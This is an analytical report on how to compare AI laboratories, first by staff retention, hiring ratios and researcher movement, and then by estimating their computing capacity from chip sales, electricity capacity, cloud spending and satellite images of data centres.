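The difference in retention between Anthropic and DeepMind is too small to mean much. In a group of 150 recruits, a measured retention rate of 80% would have a 90% interval of roughly 75% to 85%. The gap between those two companies and OpenAI is more likely to be real. Meta's figure may cover the whole company, because SignalFire notes that LinkedIn does not list Meta's AI division separately. Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) cautions that OpenAI and Anthropic were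 small and had short histories, which makes their retention hard to judge. The people in this group had joined by early 2023, so the figures show little about retention since the bidding for researchers intensified. SignalFire's 2026 report has no new retention rates for individual laboratories.

### Hiring between companies

Nolan reports newer data from Zeki Data, a British firm that used public information to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering at ten companies. In 2025, Anthropic hired 22 such people for each one who left, while OpenAI hired 5.7 and Meta 3. DeepMind's ratio of hires to departures fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2 in the third quarter of 2026.

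These ratios depend on growth as well as loyalty. If two companies of 1,000 people each lose 100 in a year, and one hires 1,000 while the other hires 200, their ratios are 10 and 2 even though staff were equally likely to leave. An assessor who knows the growth rate can correct for this:

share of staff leaving = yearly growth rate ÷ (hires per leaver − 1)

Zeki estimates that research and engineering staff grew by about 152% a year at Anthropic and 97% at OpenAI. With those rates, the formula gives yearly losses of about 7% of start-of-year staff at Anthropic and 21% at OpenAI. These figures are rough because the growth rates seem to be averages since 2022, while the hiring ratios are for 2025. The loss rates still favour Anthropic, but by less than the raw ratios do.

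The ratios also vary greatly between sources. Tech Today's *SignalFire*, repeating a figure from the *Wall Street Journal*, gives SignalFire's 2025 ratio for Anthropic as 2.68, about an eighth of Zeki's. SignalFire counted engineers, while Zeki counted a narrower set of research and technical roles, which may explain part of the difference. Missed departures may explain more. A company with 220 hires and 10 known leavers has a ratio of 22, but if another 10 people left without updating their online profiles, the true ratio is 11.

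Comparisons of movement between two companies need to account for the companies' sizes. Fortune (2025) reported SignalFire's finding that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse, and almost 11 times more likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic than the reverse. If those are ratios of the number of moves, they may partly reflect company size, because a large company will lose more people to a small one than it gains even when employees at both are equally likely to switch. Dividing the number of moves in each direction by the headcount of the company people are leaving removes this effect.

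DeepMind may have more specialists in language models and multimodal systems than it did a year ago, even if their share of its staff has fallen. Zeki found that these specialists made up 19.2% of the people who left in the past year but only 15.6% of those who joined, which Nolan describes as a net loss. At two hires per leaver, though, DeepMind would have hired about 31 of them for every 19 who left.

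Nolan also reports that 13 of the AlphaFold2 paper's 29 authors have left DeepMind since it published the 2021 work on predicting the shapes of proteins. That is about 11% a year over five years, close to the rate SignalFire's data imply for DeepMind's recruits. Who left matters more than the rate, and those who left include John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold and went to Anthropic. DeepMind also reassigned most of the original authors to other projects, so a team can break up even when its members stay.

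### Whether leading Chinese researchers stay in the United States

American laboratories employ many researchers from China. If many of these researchers returned, American laboratories could become weaker and their Chinese rivals stronger. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, tracked the researchers who wrote a random sample of 175 papers from NeurIPS 2019, a leading AI conference. Of the 675 authors, 100 had first degrees from Chinese universities and were at US institutions in 2019. By 2025, 87 were still at US institutions, 10 had moved to Chinese ones and 3 were elsewhere.

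With 100 people, the 90% interval for the share who stayed is roughly 80% to 92%. The study classified institutions by headquarters location, so someone who moved to an American company's laboratory in Beijing would apparently count as having stayed. The ten who left were also unusually influential. One of them, Yang Zhilin, founded Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models.

Newer researchers seem more likely to work in China. According to The Economist, 12% of the Chinese researchers with foreign graduate degrees at NeurIPS 2019 had returned to China, and by 2025 the share was 28%. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*, citing the same analysis, reports that nearly 70% of researchers with Chinese first degrees were in China in 2025, more than double the 2019 share.

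These results are compatible with Sheehan and Zhuang's because that study followed people already settled in the United States, while each NeurIPS sample brings in new authors. But the conference figures may exaggerate the shift. Researchers at secretive American companies publish less and so drop out of the samples, and of the 87 who stayed, 41 now work for US companies. The evidence suggests that an American laboratory has a low risk of losing its established Chinese staff and a greater risk of finding fewer new recruits.

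### Students and staff who don't publish

A large proportion of core contributors at China's leading AI laboratories were students, according to Nathan Lambert, an American AI researcher who visited most of those laboratories in 2026 and wrote Interconnects' *Notes from inside China's AI labs*. He said OpenAI and Anthropic offered no internships. Interconnected (2026), an account of the same trip, describes internships of one or two years with full access to data and computing, and an average age in the mid-20s. Neither account gives the percentage of students. Lingua Sinica's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs*, by someone else on the trip, warns that the people they met were trying to make a good impression.

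Lambert thinks students are an advantage because they learn quickly and have few fixed ideas about what should work. But they also distort most of the usual measures, because they have few citations, may give a university as their affiliation, and can look like departures when their internships end. An assessor should use homepages and graduation dates to count them separately, and check how many later join the company. A team that depends on students may be strong now but could lose much of its experience in one graduation season.

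Citations also miss engineers who build data and training systems. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into a useful assistant, used no new algorithms. It attributes essentially all the gains at that stage to better training tasks and better simulated environments for the model to practise in. It also describes new methods elsewhere in the model, so inventive research still mattered, but an assessor who counted only well-cited authors would overlook many of the people responsible for the improvement.

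Job titles on public profiles can help with this, and Zeki's count includes research engineers and machine-learning engineers whether or not they publish. Total headcount is a poor substitute because it includes many people who don't do research. SignalFire (2026) estimates that staff in recruitment, human resources, finance and legal roles make up 16.6% of employees at leading AI laboratories, not counting sales, marketing and design.

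### Compute per researcher

A good team can do little without chips for its experiments. A simple measure is:

compute per researcher = computing capacity for research ÷ research and engineering staff

A company with 30,000 H100e for research and 300 researchers has 100 H100e per researcher, while one with 300,000 H100e and 1,000 researchers has 300. The chip count should exclude chips that serve users, and the researcher count should include students who run experiments. Companies rarely publish either number, so the estimate is usually a wide range.

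The ratio of compute to researchers helps show what is holding a company back. Interconnects reports that a shortage of Nvidia chips limited progress at every Chinese laboratory. A company short of chips may gain more from extra chips than from extra researchers, and losing a few people may slow it less than its rivals expect. A high ratio shows only that researchers are well equipped.

### Whether talent measures predict better models

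The closest evidence comes from *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026), which compares models' benchmark results after adjusting for training compute and release date. All the major developers got more performance from each unit of compute than small developers. Better staff could explain this advantage, but so could better data or more experiments.

The study also found that models at the 90th percentile turned compute into benchmark performance 41 times more efficiently than models at the 10th. The calculation had already removed each developer's average effect, so this gap reflects differences between individual models and can't be explained by a single score for the quality of a company's staff.

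No published study appears to show that citations, retention or hiring ratios predict which company will build the better model. A proper test would record these measures at a fixed date and compare them with how well each company's later models perform per unit of compute. With ten developers, as in the study's main comparison, a correlation must exceed about 0.63 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, so the test could detect only a strong relationship.

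For now, talent measures are more useful for spotting changes within one company than for ranking several. If five people who signed every report leave in the same year, that is a warning sign, whatever their h-indexes. A more direct way to compare companies' skill is to look at how much performance each has got from its compute in the past, though this reflects the team that built those models, and some of its members may have since left.

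## Estimating compute from chip sales and ownership

To compare companies by compute per researcher, or by how much performance they get from their compute, an assessor first has to estimate the compute. Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs, the main AI laboratories inside Google and Meta, use chips that belong to their parent companies. The usual method for such laboratories starts with chipmakers' sales and narrows them down:

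laboratory's compute = chips sold × owner's share × H100e per chip × share in operation × laboratory's share

The evidence is strongest for the formula's first input, chip revenue, which listed chipmakers report, and weakest for its last, the AI laboratory's share of its parent company's compute, which neither Google nor Meta publishes.

### From revenue to chips

For Nvidia, an estimator can work from the AI computing revenue it reports each quarter:

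chips sold = revenue × share of revenue from that chip ÷ average price

In the year to January 2025, Nvidia's AI computing revenue was $102.3 billion. Epoch AI assumes that 95–99% of such revenue comes from hardware, and attributes about 80% of sales in this period to the Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200. At Epoch's central price of $28,200 per chip, Nvidia would have sold about 2.8 million Hopper chips. Prices from $32,000 down to $25,000, the range Epoch uses, give 2.5 to 3.2 million. The price is uncertain partly because Nvidia sells some chips inside complete servers, so some of the revenue pays for other components.

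Jensen Huang's sales figures provide a check on Epoch AI's model. He said that Nvidia had sold 4 million Hopper chips outside China by October 2025, while the model estimates 4.3 million. The model underestimates sales of the newer Blackwell chips, so it may attribute too much revenue to Hopper.

Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, and buys them from the chip company Broadcom. Broadcom's AI chip revenue was about $20 billion in 2025. Roughly 65% came from custom processors, and Google probably accounted for about 90% of that, or around $12 billion. There is no public price, so Epoch AI estimates what each version costs to make and adds Broadcom's profit margin:

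price = production cost ÷ (1 − gross margin)

At a 60% margin, a chip that costs Broadcom $1,000 to make sells for $2,500. Epoch AI's median prices range from $2,300 for the old TPUv4i to $12,000 for the TPUv7.

The assumed mix of chip versions can affect a compute estimate more than the total spent. In January 2026, *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) revised its assumptions to have Google switching to newer TPUs more quickly. This raised the estimated number of TPUs by only 5%, but their estimated compute by 36%.

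Estimates of chip numbers can be far off without revenue data, as happened with Amazon's Trainium chips. You et al. first inferred from the size of two large data-centre campuses that Amazon had deployed 2.5 million Trainium2 chips, with a plausible range of 2 to 3 million. Amazon then disclosed a figure of 1.4 million, well below this range. You et al. had assumed that the two campuses held about half of all Trainium2 chips, but the share was probably closer to 70%.

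### Dividing the chips among owners

Nvidia regularly tells investors what share of its data-centre revenue comes from its largest customers, but it changes the group it describes. For most of 2025, it put the share from "large cloud service providers" at about 50%, which Epoch AI takes to mean Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. For the quarter ending in January 2026, it put the share from "hyperscalers", a group that also includes Meta, at slightly over 50%. The combined share of these five companies had fallen, although the reported percentage barely changed.

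On average, financial analysts estimate that Microsoft accounted for about 19% of Nvidia's total revenue in 2024, Meta for about 9.5%, and Amazon and Google for about 7% each. Data centres brought in about 88% of Nvidia's revenue that year, so Meta's share of data-centre revenue was 9.5% ÷ 0.88, or about 11%.

Capital spending, the money a company puts into buildings and equipment, can show whether these shares are still plausible a year later. If Meta's share had stayed at 11% in 2025, Nvidia would have received a smaller part of Meta's capital spending while Meta was expanding its AI work. Epoch AI therefore raised the share to about 13%. The check works less well for Google and Amazon, which also spend heavily on their own chips and, in Amazon's case, on warehouses.

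Large buyers also get more chips for their money. If hyperscalers receive a discount *d* and make up a share *h* of the market, the correction is:

extra chips per dollar = (1 − *h* × *d*) ÷ (1 − *d*)

With half the market and a discount of 5–10%, hyperscalers get 3–6% more chips than they would in proportion to their share of revenue. A rough estimate for Google takes 9% of the 13 million H100e that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025 and increases the result by 5% to account for the discount. This gives 1.23 million H100e, the same as the median in Epoch AI's full model.

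Epoch AI estimates that chipmakers had sold 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, more than half of them that year. If the total triples in 2026, as it did in 2025, it will reach about 60 million. Epoch AI finds that the five hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Google alone had about 25%, and Chinese companies together had just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips.

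### Chips waiting for installation

Chipmakers book revenue when they deliver to their immediate customer, which is often a company that assembles servers. The chips then have to be put into servers, shipped to a data centre and installed. CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in AI chips, reported in early 2025 that it took about three months from delivery to earning revenue. By the end of the year it could deploy some chips within weeks of getting access to a finished data centre.

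Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) assumes a deployment lag of between half a quarter and two quarters, with a median of about one, but acknowledges that detailed evidence is lacking. The lag matters most for companies that are growing fast:

share in operation = chips owned one lag ago ÷ chips owned now

Google's stock of AI chips grew 3.7-fold in 2025, from about 1.36 million to 4.98 million H100e. If it grew steadily at that rate, 85% of the chips would be running if each took half a quarter to start, 72% if each took one quarter and 52% if each took two. A company whose stock had not grown would need no correction for this lag.

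Assuming the same installation lag for all chips can also mislead. Suppose the number of chips a company owns triples every year, and two-thirds of its new chips wait a year for installation while the rest start work at once. About 56% of its chips are running, but an assessor who applied the typical one-year lag to all of them would estimate 33%.

Some critics think the backlog is much larger. *Where're All The AI Chips?* (Zitron, 2026) argues that more than $200 billion worth of GPUs are sitting in warehouses. Nvidia's total sales were about $70 billion a quarter at the end of 2025, so this would be nearly three quarters' worth of sales at that rate, or fewer at the higher rate of 2026. A lag of three quarters at the end of 2025 would have left only 38% of Google's chips running. Epoch AI argues that continued growth in sales is evidence against a lasting backlog, because customers who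 couldn't install their chips would eventually stop buying more. But it accepts that customers may stockpile for a while to secure supplies, so its argument is stronger for past years than for the latest few quarters.

### Google DeepMind at the end of 2025

Epoch AI's estimate for DeepMind uses every step of the method. The figures are in millions of H100e except where marked as percentages.

| Step | Median | 90% interval |
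|---|---|---|
| Google's own TPUs | 3.73 | 3.07–4.55 |
| Google's Nvidia chips | 1.23 | 0.95–1.58 |
| All chips owned | 4.98 | 4.25–5.85 |
| Share in operation | 69% | 55–88% |
| Chips in operation | 3.42 | 2.62–4.55 |
| DeepMind's share of those | 46% | 32–67% |
| DeepMind's compute | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |

The medians don't multiply or add up exactly, because each comes from a simulation.

DeepMind's share is itself the result of a calculation. Google's cloud business rents chips to outside customers and also runs DeepMind's Gemini models for businesses. The finance chief of Alphabet, Google's parent company, said that about half of its machine-learning compute went to the cloud business in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that DeepMind's work and models took 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the internal half:

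DeepMind's share = 0.5 × 35% + 0.5 × 57% = 46%

The 35% comes from comparing Google with its rivals. The cloud half contained about 2 million H100e. OpenAI and Anthropic probably sold more AI services to businesses than Google did, and Anthropic likely served all its users with less than 1 million H100e. Epoch AI therefore doubts that Gemini's business customers needed as much as half of Google's cloud compute.

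Alphabet's accounts include $16.76 billion in 2025 for "Alphabet-level activities", which are mainly shared AI research and development. Epoch AI thinks this weakly suggests that DeepMind used about 1 million H100e for research, which would be nearly 60% of the running chips in the internal half. Serving Gemini to consumers takes more chips, but Google also needs AI chips for advertising, search, translation and maps.

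SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, estimated that DeepMind's training took about 40% of all Google's compute. If all of that came from the internal half, it would use 80% of that half, leaving a fifth for Gemini's consumer users and all of Google's other internal AI work, which seems too little. Epoch AI notes the conflict but does not resolve it. It is also unclear whether Alphabet's 50–50 split refers to money, electricity or computing power.

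### What drives the range

An assessor can find the most important input by changing one at a time and keeping the others at their medians. Another way is to divide the top of each input's interval by the bottom, take the logarithm and square it. When inputs are independent and multiply together, these squares show roughly how much each adds to the total uncertainty. Applied to Epoch AI's intervals for DeepMind, the two methods give:

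| Input | DeepMind's compute if only this input varies | Share of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Chips owned | 1.35–1.86 million | 12% |
| Share in operation | 1.26–2.02 million | 25% |
| DeepMind's share | 1.09–2.29 million | 63% |

DeepMind's share therefore causes more uncertainty than the other two inputs combined, and it also depends most on judgement. Epoch AI says estimating it involved "significant guesswork". If Google published the share, the interval would shrink to about 1.2 to 2.1 million. Better data on TPU sales would narrow it much less.

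The width of the interval also makes it harder to compare companies. Epoch AI's median estimate for OpenAI is 1.74 million H100e, slightly above its median for DeepMind. If the errors in the two estimates are independent, there is only about a 60% chance that OpenAI had more compute than DeepMind.

Changes over time are even harder to estimate. Epoch AI estimates DeepMind's compute at 420,000 H100e at the end of 2024, which would mean nearly fourfold growth in a year. But Google did not disclose its cloud split for 2024, so Epoch AI reused its 2025 estimate of DeepMind's share with a wider range, which it calls "a fairly unprincipled guess".

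### Meta's competing uses

Meta did not rent out chips to cloud customers in 2025, so there was no cloud share to estimate. The main competing use of its chips was recommendation systems, the models that choose which posts and advertisements each user sees. These are now large AI models themselves, and they support an advertising business worth over $200 billion a year.

Epoch AI estimates that Meta owned 2.31 million H100e at the end of 2025, about four-fifths from Nvidia and the rest from AMD. About 74% of these chips, or 1.72 million H100e, were in operation. Epoch AI attributes 52% of the operating chips, or 892,000 H100e, to Meta Superintelligence Labs, and adds about 91,000 that Meta may have rented from cloud companies. Its median estimate of the lab's total is 996,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 606,000 to 1.64 million.

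The interval for the laboratory's share is 33% to 81%. Changing the share alone moves the total from about 660,000 to 1.48 million, and the share accounts for about 70% of the uncertainty in the estimate of the laboratory's owned chips. Epoch AI describes its choice as rough and "vibe-sy".

Meta's laboratory could have received more than half of the company's new chips in 2025, even though Meta said early that year that most of its capital spending would go to its core business. Core spending also includes spending unrelated to AI. Suppose 70% of all capital spending went to AI and 51% went to the core business. If the 30% not spent on AI all belonged to the core business, recommendation systems would get the remaining 21%. That is 30% of the AI spending, which would leave 70% for the laboratory.

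Other evidence suggests a roughly even split. In mid-2025, analysts on a podcast estimated that recommendation systems used 50–60% of Meta's GPUs. SemiAnalysis estimated that about half of the compute Meta added that year went to the laboratory. Meta then hired many leading researchers, and Mark Zuckerberg promised them "industry-leading levels of compute". The laboratory's share may have risen as a result, but Meta has not published a figure to confirm this.

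### Why most AI compute goes elsewhere

*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the compute of the five American developers that Epoch AI believes have the most: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI, formerly xAI. The median estimates add up to about 6.1 million H100e at the end of 2025. That was about 38% of the 16 million running worldwide, assuming a one-quarter deployment lag.

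A two-quarter lag implies a world total of 12 million. It also means that fewer of Google's and Meta's chips were running, which lowers the five developers' total from 6.1 million to about 5.6 million, or 47%. The finding that they used less than half of the world's AI compute therefore still holds, though only narrowly. Dividing 6.1 million by 12 million would give 51%, but that would be inconsistent because it applies the longer lag only to the world total.

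No one has published a full breakdown of the rest. Epoch AI suggests it includes recommendation systems, smaller developers of language models, companies running open-weight models, and AI for images, biology and robotics. It also includes chips that cloud companies such as Microsoft own and use to offer OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to customers, which may add as much as 5 percentage points to the frontier developers' share.

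The finding describes the end of 2025 and may not hold for long. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled that year while the world's tripled. If OpenAI and Anthropic together had 20% of the total, and both continued to quadruple their compute each year while the world's tripled, their share would reach 40% in about two and a half years.

### Common counting errors

Counting sold chips as already running would raise the DeepMind estimate from 1.58 million to about 2.3 million H100e. The same error can distort a ranking when the sources count chips at different stages. Epoch AI's ownership figures count Google's chips when Broadcom or Nvidia sells them, but mostly count xAI's once its data centres are operating. This makes xAI look smaller relative to Google than it was.

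Double counting happens when an assessor adds chips counted by owner to chips counted by user. Anthropic rents TPUs from Google, so adding Anthropic's 1.19 million H100e to Google's 4.98 million counts some chips twice. Epoch AI notes that Microsoft rents chips from smaller cloud companies and then rents them to its own customers, so one chip could appear under three companies. To avoid this, Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) does not count tenants separately from the operators whose clusters they use. An assessor who wants to know what each developer can use should instead count rented chips under the tenant and subtract them from the owner's total.

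Leaving out in-house chips distorts the estimate most for Google. Counting only its Nvidia chips would give DeepMind about 390,000 H100e, a quarter of the full figure. Epoch AI's data leave out the chips Meta and Microsoft design for themselves. Meta has deployed hundreds of thousands of these, but most are probably older models with a small fraction of an H100's computing power. Epoch AI thinks all the chips it does not track make up less than 10% of the world's AI compute.

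An assessor can also make the opposite mistake by assuming that Google owns every TPU. That was a safe assumption until the end of 2025, but Anthropic has since ordered $21 billion worth of TPUs directly from Broadcom. Epoch AI expected Anthropic's purchases to make up 10–20% of TPU production in 2026. *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to about 2 million H100s. If 15% of those went to Anthropic, crediting them all to Google would overstate Google's purchases by about 300,000 H100-equivalents.

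## Estimating rented compute from electricity use and cloud bills

OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute is hard to estimate from chip sales, because cloud companies buy nearly all the chips these two developers use. An assessor can instead estimate it from the electricity the chips draw or the rent the developer pays for them. This is easier for OpenAI, because it is the only leading developer to have published its electrical capacity for several years, and the press has reported its cloud bills.

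### From gigawatts to chips

The power route divides electrical capacity by the power each chip needs:

H100e = power of the computing equipment ÷ power per chip × H100e per chip

The power per chip has to include a share of the server and network around it. Epoch AI puts an H100 at 1,275 watts with its server, and adds 14% for other computing equipment to reach 1,453 watts. A Blackwell GB200 needs 2,090 watts but counts as 2.53 H100 equivalents (H100e). One megawatt can therefore run about 690 H100s, or enough GB200s to provide about 1,210 H100e.

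OpenAI does not publish its mix of chips. Epoch AI assumes that the capacity OpenAI added each year had the same mix of chips Nvidia was selling, after a deployment lag, and that older chips stay in use because cloud contracts run for several years. This implies about three Hopper chips for every two Blackwells at the end of 2025, which works out to 945 H100e per megawatt.

OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, disclosed the company's data center capacity in January 2026. It had grown from 200 megawatts to about 1,900 megawatts in two years, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reveals its data center capacity tripled to 1.9GW in 2025* (2026). At 945 H100e per megawatt, that is about 1.80 million H100e. Epoch AI's full model gives 1.74 million, partly because it includes some older, less efficient A100s.

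Assessors have to update the mix every year. OpenAI added about 700 H100e per megawatt in 2024 and about 1,040 in 2025. An assessor who used the 2024 figure for both years would put OpenAI at 1.3 million H100e at the end of 2025, about a quarter too low.

Confusing the power used by computing equipment (IT power) with the power used by the whole site can cause a larger error. A data centre also needs electricity for cooling and loses some in power conversion. The ratio of site power to IT power is the power usage effectiveness (PUE), for which Epoch AI uses values from 1.1 to 1.7. If OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts referred to whole sites, its IT power would be between 1.1 and 1.7 gigawatts, and its compute could be as low as just over 1 million H100e. Epoch AI thinks there is a 90% chance that OpenAI meant IT power, because technology companies usually quote it.

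### From cloud bills to chips

The spending route divides what a company pays by the price of running one H100e for a year, which has 8,760 hours:

H100e = yearly spending rate ÷ (price per H100e-hour × 8,760)

The spending rate in the formula is the annualized rate on a given date, not the total for the year. OpenAI reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. If its spending grew steadily, the rate was about $10.2 billion a year at the end of 2024 and $24.4 billion a year at the end of 2025. At $1.70 per H100e-hour, the second rate pays for 1.64 million H100e, the same as the median in Epoch AI's spending model. Using the 2025 total of $16.3 billion instead would give 1.09 million, which is closer to OpenAI's average for 2025.

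The rental price has to be per H100e, not per chip. In August 2025, SemiAnalysis found GB200s renting for $3.30 an hour, or $1.30 per H100e-hour. Short contracts and additional services cost more. OpenAI's spending would pay for 2 million H100e at $1.40 per H100e-hour, or 1.4 million at $2.00.

Epoch AI's two models give these medians and 90% intervals for OpenAI:

| | Power route | Spending route |
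|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 384,000 (276,000–485,000) | 506,000 (297,000–773,000) |
| End of 2025 | 1.74 million (1.25–2.19 million) | 1.64 million (1.14–2.41 million) |

### How much the agreement confirms

The two median estimates for 2025 differ by only 6%, but that is partly luck, since neither method is accurate to within 6%. For 2024, the estimate based on spending is 32% higher than the one based on power.

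The timing of OpenAI's spending growth could explain why the two estimates for 2024 differ. If spending was still only about $7.7 billion a year at the end of 2024, the spending method would also give 384,000 H100e. But spending would then have had to rise faster during 2025 to reach the same total, ending the year at an annual rate of nearly $30 billion. At $1.70 per H100e-hour, that would raise the 2025 estimate to about 2 million H100e, and the two methods would disagree for 2025 instead.

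The routes are also not fully independent. Epoch AI explained in its May 2026 newsletter that it read the 1.9 gigawatts as IT power partly because this fits the spending estimate better. An assessor who uses the cloud bill to interpret the power figure can't count the match between them as independent confirmation. Both figures probably came from inside OpenAI, and both probably leave out the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers.

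The agreement between the two routes does make a very large error unlikely. If OpenAI had 800,000 H100e, or 3 million, both routes would have to be badly wrong in the same direction. Epoch AI prefers the power route because OpenAI disclosed its year-end capacity, whereas the year-end spending rate has to be inferred from annual totals.

Nvidia's annual report provides a weak third check. Nvidia reported that one "AI research and deployment company", which is how OpenAI describes itself, accounted for a meaningful amount of its revenue through cloud services. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was using about 13% of all the computing power Nvidia had sold, but Nvidia gave no percentage to compare with this.

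### Anthropic in 2024 and 2025

Nobody has published Anthropic's electrical capacity for the end of 2024, so Epoch AI uses the spending route. Anthropic's cloud bill was reportedly $2.5 billion in 2024 and $6.8 billion in 2025. Steady growth would put the rate between the two years at about $4 billion. Epoch AI uses $3.58 billion because it thinks growth was probably faster later in 2025. It assumes a price of $1.95 per H100e-hour, slightly below the usual rent for an H100 at the time, since Anthropic signs long contracts and uses many cheaper chips:

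$3.58 billion ÷ ($1.95 × 8,760) = about 209,000 H100e

The 90% interval runs from 145,000 to 298,000.

Epoch AI estimates Anthropic's compute at the end of 2025 from a power figure of 1.4 gigawatts. Anthropic uses Amazon's Trainium2 and Google's TPUs as well as Nvidia's chips, so the conversion from power to compute can't rely on Nvidia's sales mix. Epoch AI estimates that Trainium2 chips took about 52% of the power and delivered 754 H100e per megawatt, while the rest delivered 977. Its simulation averages 865 H100e per megawatt and gives a total of 1.19 million H100e, with a 90% interval of 842,000 to 1.72 million. Raising Trainium2's share of the power from 20% to 80% lowers the estimate by only 15%.

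The 1.4-gigawatt figure matters much more, and it comes from an OpenAI memo about its rival Anthropic. Quartz (2026) reports that OpenAI sent the memo to investors in April 2026, when both companies were moving towards going public, and used it to argue that its own infrastructure gave it a structural lead. OpenAI may also have known little about Anthropic's contracts. Epoch AI allows for a range of 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts.

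Wallstreetcn's *报道：Anthropic计划年底拥有约5吉瓦可用算力，明年再翻番*, a Chinese summary of a later *New York Times* article from September 2026, cites people familiar with the matter who gave a similar figure for Anthropic's capacity at the end of 2025, about 1.5 gigawatts. This makes the memo more credible, unless they were repeating its figure.

### Why Anthropic's bill looks too small

Anthropic's cloud bill in 2025 was 42% of OpenAI's, but its year-end capacity was 74% of OpenAI's. If Anthropic had paid the same price per H100e-hour as OpenAI, its bill would have covered only about 770,000 H100e at the end of the year, about a third fewer than the power-based estimate.

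Epoch AI suggests that much of this capacity arrived late in the year, which we can roughly test using accounts Anthropic has since published. Sacra, a research firm, reports that Anthropic spent $4.381 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2025. If that figure covers the same expenses as the $6.8 billion, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion in the last quarter, or 36% of the year's total. Steady growth from 2024 would have produced 35%. If OpenAI's spending also grew steadily, at its own rate, 34% of its total would have fallen in that quarter. Anthropic's bill would then be 44% of OpenAI's in the last quarter, compared with 42% for the full year. Late growth therefore seems to explain little of the gap, unless many chips came into use in the last weeks of December or Anthropic's two expense figures cover different things.

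Less efficient chips don't explain much either. Converting both companies' power to H100e lowers Anthropic's share from 74% to 68%.

Cheaper chips could account for most of what remains. If its spending grew steadily, Anthropic was spending about $10.8 billion a year at the end of 2025. To run 1.19 million H100e at that rate of spending, it would have to pay $1.03 per H100e-hour, compared with an equivalent figure of $1.60 for OpenAI. Such a large discount is possible, since SemiAnalysis estimates that Google's TPUv7 costs 44% less per hour to own and run than a GB200 with similar arithmetic power. Anthropic's price depends on how much of such savings Amazon and Google pass on, which neither has disclosed.

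The definitions may also differ. If the memo gave IT power for OpenAI but site power for Anthropic, adjusting for a PUE of 1.2 would reduce Anthropic's power from 74% to 61% of OpenAI's. OpenAI's motive to understate Anthropic's capacity can't explain the gap, because correcting an understatement would widen it.

### Checking capacity at the sites

Satellite images of data centres provide evidence that doesn't depend on either company's word. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* explains that large data centres are hard to hide because their chips need huge amounts of cooling equipment. Much of it stands on the roof or beside the building, where satellites can photograph it. Epoch AI's method, quoted in an article reposted on Poliverso, is to identify the type of cooling and count the units and the fans on each one.

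Suppose an image shows 300 cooling units that can each remove 1.5 megawatts of heat. Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so the site can support up to 450 megawatts of IT power, or 375 if a sixth of the units are spares. The assessor then converts the IT power to H100e using the power route.

Permits provide a second way to estimate a data centre's power draw. Cleanview, which tracks data-centre projects, found that air-quality permits often list the models and capacities of a site's gas turbines, which companies leave out of press releases. TechSpot reports that Epoch AI combined turbine permits with land-use maps and images of the cooling equipment to estimate that Meta's Prometheus data centre in Ohio draws about 691 megawatts. Permits show what a company may build, so the assessor needs images to see how much of it exists. The Federation of American Scientists'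 *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* also recommends images as an independent check, because permits and company publications are not reliable enough alone.

Satellite images can also help show when capacity came online. SpaceX, which owns the Colossus data centres near Memphis, disclosed 1.0 gigawatt of capacity for the end of March 2026 but gave no figure for the end of 2025. Epoch AI's satellite-based model suggests that Colossus 2 still had only its first 110,000 chips in January 2026. Epoch AI therefore put the chance that any of the next 110,000 were working by the end of 2025 at one in three.

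Satellite images don't show which chips are inside a building or who is renting them. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, a record of a Google data centre in Nebraska, estimates 237 megawatts of IT power and 199,000 H100 equivalents (H100e), but lists Google DeepMind as only a speculative user. Epoch AI expects the site to reach 395 megawatts and 904,000 H100e in 2028, which would raise its power by two-thirds and its compute 4.5-fold. An assessor who watched only the cooling equipment, which indicates power use, would therefore miss most of the growth in compute.

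### Project Rainier

The best physical evidence of Anthropic's rented compute is Project Rainier, a group of data centres that Amazon built for it. Epoch AI estimates that the main campus, in Indiana, held about 700,000 Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025. These are equivalent to about 470,000 H100s and need over 600 megawatts of IT power. Many press reports describe the campus as built for Anthropic, so Epoch AI assumes that Anthropic is its only user or by far the largest.

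The campus therefore accounts for about 40% of Epoch AI's estimate for Anthropic. Amazon has another large data centre, in Mississippi, with about 200,000 H100e. It probably also serves Anthropic, though the evidence is weaker. Together, the two sites suggest that Anthropic had 500,000 to 700,000 H100e of Trainium2 chips.

This helps to choose between the two readings of Anthropic's bill. If Anthropic had only 770,000 H100e in total, 300,000 would remain outside the Indiana campus. If it also used all of the Mississippi site, only 100,000 would remain for the Nvidia chips and TPUs it rents from Amazon and Google, and Epoch AI believes it rents many of these. The higher estimate, based on electricity use, fits the sites better and implies that Anthropic paid a low price for its compute.

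In April 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was using over one million Trainium2 chips, though some of them may have arrived after the end of 2025. By Epoch AI's specifications, one million of these chips would equal about 660,000 H100e and draw 870 megawatts.

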